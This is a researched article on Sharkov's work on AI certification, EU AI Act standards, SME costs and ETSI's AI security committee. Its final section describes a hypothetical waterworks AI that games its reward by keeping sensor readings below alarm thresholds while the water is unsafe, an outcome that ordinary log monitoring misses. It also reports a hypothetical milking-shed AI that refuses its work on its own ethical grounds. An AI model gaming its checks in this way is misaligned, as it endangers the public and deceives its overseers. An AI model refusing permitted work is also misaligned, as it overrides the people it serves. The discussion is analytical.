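A harmonised standard sets out a legal requirement in technical terms. The Commission requests it, a European standards body writes it, and the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the part of the law that the standard covers.

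In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards by April 2025. The European Parliament reports that they missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, was ready in July 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month, five years after Sharkov and colleagues described the field as at a very early stage.

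EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, including its documentation and its control over an AI system from design to use, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. It resembles the kind of process model Sharkov taught and appraised for years and, like those models, does not guarantee a good product. Standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging have yet to follow.

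The delay forced lawmakers to move the Act's deadlines. They did so in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They conceded that delays to standards and national assessment systems had made compliance "heavier than expected". Much of the extra burden came from the lack of standards, which supports the paper's case for them.

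Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when standards became available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If the committees miss another deadline, companies will have to comply without the standards.

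Lawmakers have partly answered the paper's question about cybersecurity. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus also writes this rule into the AI Act. The maker of medical software in the earlier example could still face separate rules for its sector, and the Omnibus directs the Commission to request further standards that reduce such duplication. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act is also recent. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates it to 18 November.

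The law requires less independent auditing than Sharkov and colleagues called for. The Omnibus clarifies that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need assessment by an outside body. The manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards instead where product-safety law allows it.

### Costs and relief for SMEs

Later estimates of the cost are much higher than the Commission's. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 AI providers and put an SME's cost of complying through harmonised standards at about €200,000 or more a year. It also reports that CEN and CENELEC were considering about 35 standards, and that a company may need six to twelve months to put just one into practice. The estimate is not directly comparable with the Commission's €5,000 to €7,000,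 which covers a single audit, and the providers had an interest in lighter rules. It still supports the objection that the audit fee is a small part of the total cost.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, Sharkov's former sponsor, was already concerned about the number of standards. In its *AI Standardisation Request*, it urged the standards bodies to adapt existing standards, for example on data quality, before writing new ones. It pointed out that small firms could not carry out some tests because they need such large data sets, and it supported a fund to bring more SMEs onto the committees.

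The Omnibus lets all SMEs use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act reserved for the very smallest firms. It also gives them priority access to a planned EU-level "sandbox", where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. All companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they have to support such learning instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lists simpler documentation for SMEs and somewhat larger companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only bought time.

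None of these measures gives SMEs more seats on the committees. The standards process has also drawn criticism from within the EU's institutions. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the AI standards are developed, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

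Sharkov and colleagues predicted that the burden on SMEs would be "unbearable". It is not yet known whether they were right, because the first high-risk duties are a year away and all figures for their cost are forecasts.

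## Talks and technical standards on AI security

Sharkov's 2021 paper was about how to certify AI. His talks deal more with attacks on AI systems, attacks that use them, and flaws in the systems themselves. Most of the talks survive as slides with a few words per point, so readers often have to infer the reasoning that connects the points.

### AI in a "cybrid" crisis

On 3 June 2019, Sharkov represented Bulgaria's defence ministry at a meeting in Athens on using AI to help manage cyber crises in the EU. The agenda from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists his twenty-minute talk, "Can we handle a Cybrid crisis without AI/ML?" "Cybrid" combines "cyber" and "hybrid".

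Much of the day was about the Blueprint, a 2017 EU plan for responding jointly to large cyber incidents. In *Blueprint European coordinated response to large-scale cybersecurity incidents and crises*, Askoxylakis (2019) presented it for the European Commission as part of the EU's rapid emergency response.

Sharkov returned to the subject in 2020 at a forum of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. His slides, *Cyber for AI <> AI for Cyber*, suggest that his answer to the Athens question was no. They describe Cyber Shockwave, a Bulgarian-British exercise held in March 2019, three months before the Athens meeting. Gas and oil distributors had to work with three ministries and three agencies while a "red team" attacked them by four routes, one of them hidden in the supply chain. The attackers also defaced websites and spread fake news and emails, with European elections approaching.

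The red team used simple AI, and Sharkov wrote that the exercise showed an "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders. He gave the result as 3.5 out of 4 after four hours and put question marks in place of the winner's name. The context implies that the attackers won, probably with one point available for each route.

The exercise is weak evidence that defenders need AI, because nobody repeated it without AI. Sharkov also noted that organisations lacked standard operating procedures or had not put them into practice, and that cooperation between industry and the state was a problem. Better procedures might have helped the defenders more than better software.

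Sharkov proposed adding AI to the "systems of systems" that his laboratory studies. Many organisations have a security operations centre, where staff watch for signs of attack. He wanted these centres to use AI and share what they saw, so that together they would have a live picture of an incident. He warned that the "smarter" the systems are, the "looser" the coupling between them becomes. He probably meant that systems which make more of their own decisions are harder for the systems connected to them to predict. If so, AI would add to the problem he wanted it to solve.

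### Data security as a condition for AI

In March 2021 Sharkov told Bloomberg TV's *Club Investor* programme that neither digitalisation nor AI could be introduced without secure data. According to a summary by Sofia Tech Park (2021), he thought protection had to keep pace with the move to digital services, which the pandemic had sped up.

Most of his examples came from medicine: diagnosis, including of COVID-19, the management of medical resources, telemedicine, and drugs matched to a patient's genome. All of these need large amounts of sensitive data. If patients don't trust a hospital to protect their records, they may refuse to share them, and if someone alters the records, a model trained on them may give wrong diagnoses.

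He also said that Moderna had based its vaccine on AI, which had selected the protein structure. This overstates AI's role. The company did use algorithms, but the stabilised form of the spike protein came from laboratory research on related coronaviruses.

Sharkov called the joint development of AI and cybersecurity under ethical rules "the European way" and an advantage for Europe. His paper that September gave more weight to the cost for small companies.

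### Quality, risk and the stop button

At the ITU forum, Sharkov divided the quality of an AI system into the quality of its knowledge, its data, its technology, and its software and hardware, plus cybersecurity. He added, in brackets, how a business uses the system, which he linked to ethical guidelines. He used much the same breakdown at an ENISA event on standards in February 2023.

He wrote it as a sum, but strength in one part cannot make up for weakness in another; excellent software, for example, will not fix a model trained on bad data. He may have included "knowledge" because of his early work on expert systems. The breakdown also lets an assessor examine each part separately, much as a maturity model does.

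In the February 2023 talk, he also sorted the risks of AI by whether they come from the use case, the data or the technology. The example below is not his own, although he named the supervision of industrial control systems as a safety issue in 2020.

Suppose a waterworks installs an AI system that reads the plant's sensors and adjusts the dose of chlorine.

- Use case: a wrong dose could make people ill across a whole town. If the same model only suggested when to service the pumps, its mistakes would matter much less.
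- Data: the plant's records may include few floods, so the model has little basis for treating muddy water. A worn sensor or an intruder could also feed it false readings.
- Technology: the model may react badly to a combination of readings that nobody tested, and the engineers cannot read its reasons. The ordinary software around it can fail too.

The division helps show who can reduce each risk. Managers can limit the system to recommending a dose, engineers can collect flood records from other plants, and testers can try unusual readings. But one accident can involve all three. For example, a gap in the flood records is dangerous mainly because the managers let the model control the chlorine.

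Sharkov also questioned whether people could always supervise such systems, asking in the ITU slides, "Is human oversight always possible/doable?" The slides contain no answer. To use the "stop button" mentioned in the February 2023 slides, an operator at the waterworks would first have to notice that something was wrong, possibly after the system had worked well for weeks. Water would keep flowing after the AI was switched off, so the plant would need a replacement, such as a simple controller that keeps the dose within fixed limits. The AI HLEG's requirements for technical robustness, which Sharkov reproduced in several of his talks, include a fallback plan.

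### "Weaponizing AI"

His October 2023 talk in Sofia was his broadest treatment of misuse. Several slides are dated 1 August, when he spoke at a workshop in Venice, so he had prepared part of the material earlier. He added a passage from the US executive order on AI, which President Biden had signed the day before the talk.

Sharkov described AI as an "enabler, defender, offender and target". To show AI as a target, he cited an experiment in which a model's confidence in recognising a stop sign fell from 99.7% to 0.9% after the sign was altered, although people could still read it easily. He also pointed out that AI could leak private information and make unfair decisions. As an example of unfairness, he cited the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm.

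His list of possible misuses of AI included cyberattacks, disinformation, mass surveillance, market manipulation, espionage and autonomous weapons. The possible culprits included soldiers, governments, companies, criminals and doomsday cults. He thought AI sold as an online service had widened this group so much that "anyone could be a malicious actor".

One slide carried the claim that the "bad guys" were faster and better at adopting AI. Its examples were Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Industroyer, malicious programs from between 2010 and 2016 that damaged or disrupted industrial equipment. These do not support the claim, because people wrote them by hand and they have no known connection with machine learning. They show instead that attackers can cause physical harm through control systems.

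Sharkov warned that weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves could reduce human control over lethal force. In 2020 and again in February 2023, he called for autonomous weapons to use explainable AI, whose reasons a person can follow. The ITU slides cited a research programme on the subject at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Explanations would help investigators find out why a weapon had hit the wrong building, but they are less useful for preventing the strike. In October Sharkov listed speed among the military advantages of AI, citing an article on defence technology, and an officer who stops to read an explanation loses some of that speed. If the officer has only a few seconds, the explanation may do little except make approval feel justified. Sharkov does not say in the slides how much delay he would accept, and he proposes no ban or specific rule on human approval.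 He ends with a general call for ethical frameworks and regulation.

In the talk, he compared AI with the atomic bomb. Near the start, he recalled that before the first nuclear test in 1945, people thought there was an "unlikely chance" it would set the atmosphere on fire. In his analogy, data was the modern fuel and algorithms were the chain reaction. On his closing slide, he called AI "a weapon that can create more dangerous weapons". He also cited James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, which describes an imagined nuclear war that starts by accident after both sides rely on AI-driven intelligence.

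Sharkov's practical advice was much closer to his usual work. He wrote that the draft AI Act would oblige companies to test and monitor high-risk systems, "but everyone is confused on how to do it properly!" He wanted a framework for quality assurance, easy testing tools and outside audits.

### The ETSI committee

Some of that work had already begun at ETSI. Its industry specification group on Securing Artificial Intelligence, ISG SAI, started in October 2019, and Sharkov presented it at the ITU forum as a source of new standards. The group did preparatory work for four years. *The Challenge of Standards for Securing AI* (Cadzow, 2023) announced that it would close and return in December 2023 as a full technical committee, TC SAI.

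Cadzow became chair of the new committee, which was due to elect its three vice-chairs in February 2024 (Cadzow, 2024, *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*). Sharkov probably took up or renewed his post then. ETSI's leaflet *Securing Artificial Intelligence* lists him as vice-chair alongside Alec Brusilovsky and Li Tieyan. ETSI wrote the leaflet while the committee's main standard was awaiting approval, so it dates from about autumn 2025.

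According to ETSI's *TC SAI*, the committee divides its work by the role AI plays in an attack. It develops protection for AI systems that might be attacked, countermeasures against AI that poses a threat, and ways to use AI in defence. At the waterworks, this would mean protecting the dosing model from false readings, blocking an AI-assisted intrusion, and using AI to spot the intruder. The three areas match the "target", "offender" and "defender" in Sharkov's October talk. ETSI now has a fourth area, for the effects of AI on society and safety.

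The wide scope was deliberate. When the industry group elected a new chair in February 2023, ETSI (2023) said that AI had to be safe, "societal" and suitable as well as secure. Cadzow nevertheless thought it unlikely that anyone could write an ethical requirement for ETSI, because its requirements have to be testable and open to only one interpretation. The committee Sharkov helps to lead can therefore supply only part of what he hoped for in his 2021 paper, which was certification that covered ethical compliance as well as security.

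### What EN 304 223 requires

The committee's best-known work is EN 304 223, a European standard adopted on 8 December 2025. ETSI (2026) announced it the following month. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The full text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

One of the cases in ETSI's separate implementation guide is a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments. Applied to such a chatbot, the main requirements would work roughly as follows:

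- Design: the developer and the hospital assess the security risks before they decide to build it. They give it access only to the systems it needs, such as the appointment calendar.
- Development: the developer keeps private training data out of the live system, records where any public training data came from, and tests the chatbot before release. It also publishes hash codes for the model's components, like the one for Bulgaria's voting software, so that the hospital can check that they are genuine.
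- Deployment: the hospital tells patients how it uses and stores their data, and explains the chatbot's limits and likely failures.
- Maintenance: the developer supplies security updates where possible, and the hospital logs what the chatbot and its users do.
- End of life: they securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

Several of the measures closest to Sharkov's concerns are only recommendations. Developers "should" build in the means for human oversight and make outputs easy for people to assess. Technical measures to support oversight become compulsory when a company relies on oversight to control a risk. Independent security testers are also only recommended, so a company can meet the standard without the outside audits that Sharkov has called for since 2021. According to the standard, AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk even after a company has applied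 the controls.

As a vice-chair, Sharkov helped to lead the committee that produced EN 304 223, but the standard should not be treated as his own work. The text credits the committee and no individual authors, and there is no public record of which provisions he proposed or changed. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists the committee's members among many contributors and does not name him. It gives a large role to two British bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose earlier guidelines and code of practice were the basis for the standard.

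EN 304 223 also has limited legal weight. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. However, Cadzow (2025) noted in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that the Commission did not invite ETSI to write standards for the AI Act. ETSI says the standard can help companies meet the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

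### Systems that act against their users

ETSI founded the industry group on the premise that autonomous machines and programs might make decisions against the "relying parties", the people and organisations that depend on them. Its announcement, published by the trade site Security Informed, said this could happen "either by design or as a result of malicious intent".

AI safety researchers have a related concern that training may give a system goals its developers never intended. If the developers of the waterworks system rewarded it for keeping the number of alarms low, it could learn to hold the readings just below the alarm threshold, even when the water is unsafe. That would be a decision against the people who drink the water, made without an attacker or any intent by the developers. The premise covers this case only if "by design" includes the unintended results of a design choice,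 which is unclear from the announcement's wording.

EN 304 223 could still help detect such a fault. It recommends that operators check their logs for unexpected behaviour and monitor a system's internal states where this helps with security. But the causes of unexpected behaviour it gives as examples are poisoned data and "data drift", a gradual change in the data a system receives. The waterworks system would be doing what its training had rewarded, with genuine data and steady performance figures. To catch the fault, someone would have to measure the safety of the water separately and compare the results with the alarms.

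In his 2025 talk, Cadzow dismissed the more dramatic versions of this concern, grouping the Skynet and HAL-9000 scenarios with "scare stories" from fiction that the committee should debunk. Yet a year earlier he had described a similar scenario, in which an AI in charge of a milking shed applies human ethics to the cows and refuses to take part. He wrote that an AI might follow an ethical code that conflicts with that of the people it was meant to assist. He used the case to argue that standards cannot settle ethics, and did not discuss how to prevent or correct such behaviour.

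These are the chair's views, and Sharkov may not share them. Web and news searches, which were not exhaustive, found no statements by Sharkov about loss of control or about AI far more capable than today's. The atomic bomb comparisons in his October 2023 talk come closest, but nearly all the dangers he listed there begin with someone choosing to misuse AI. His remarks as a minister in April 2026, reported by BTA, were about cyber threats and influence operations, which also originate with people.
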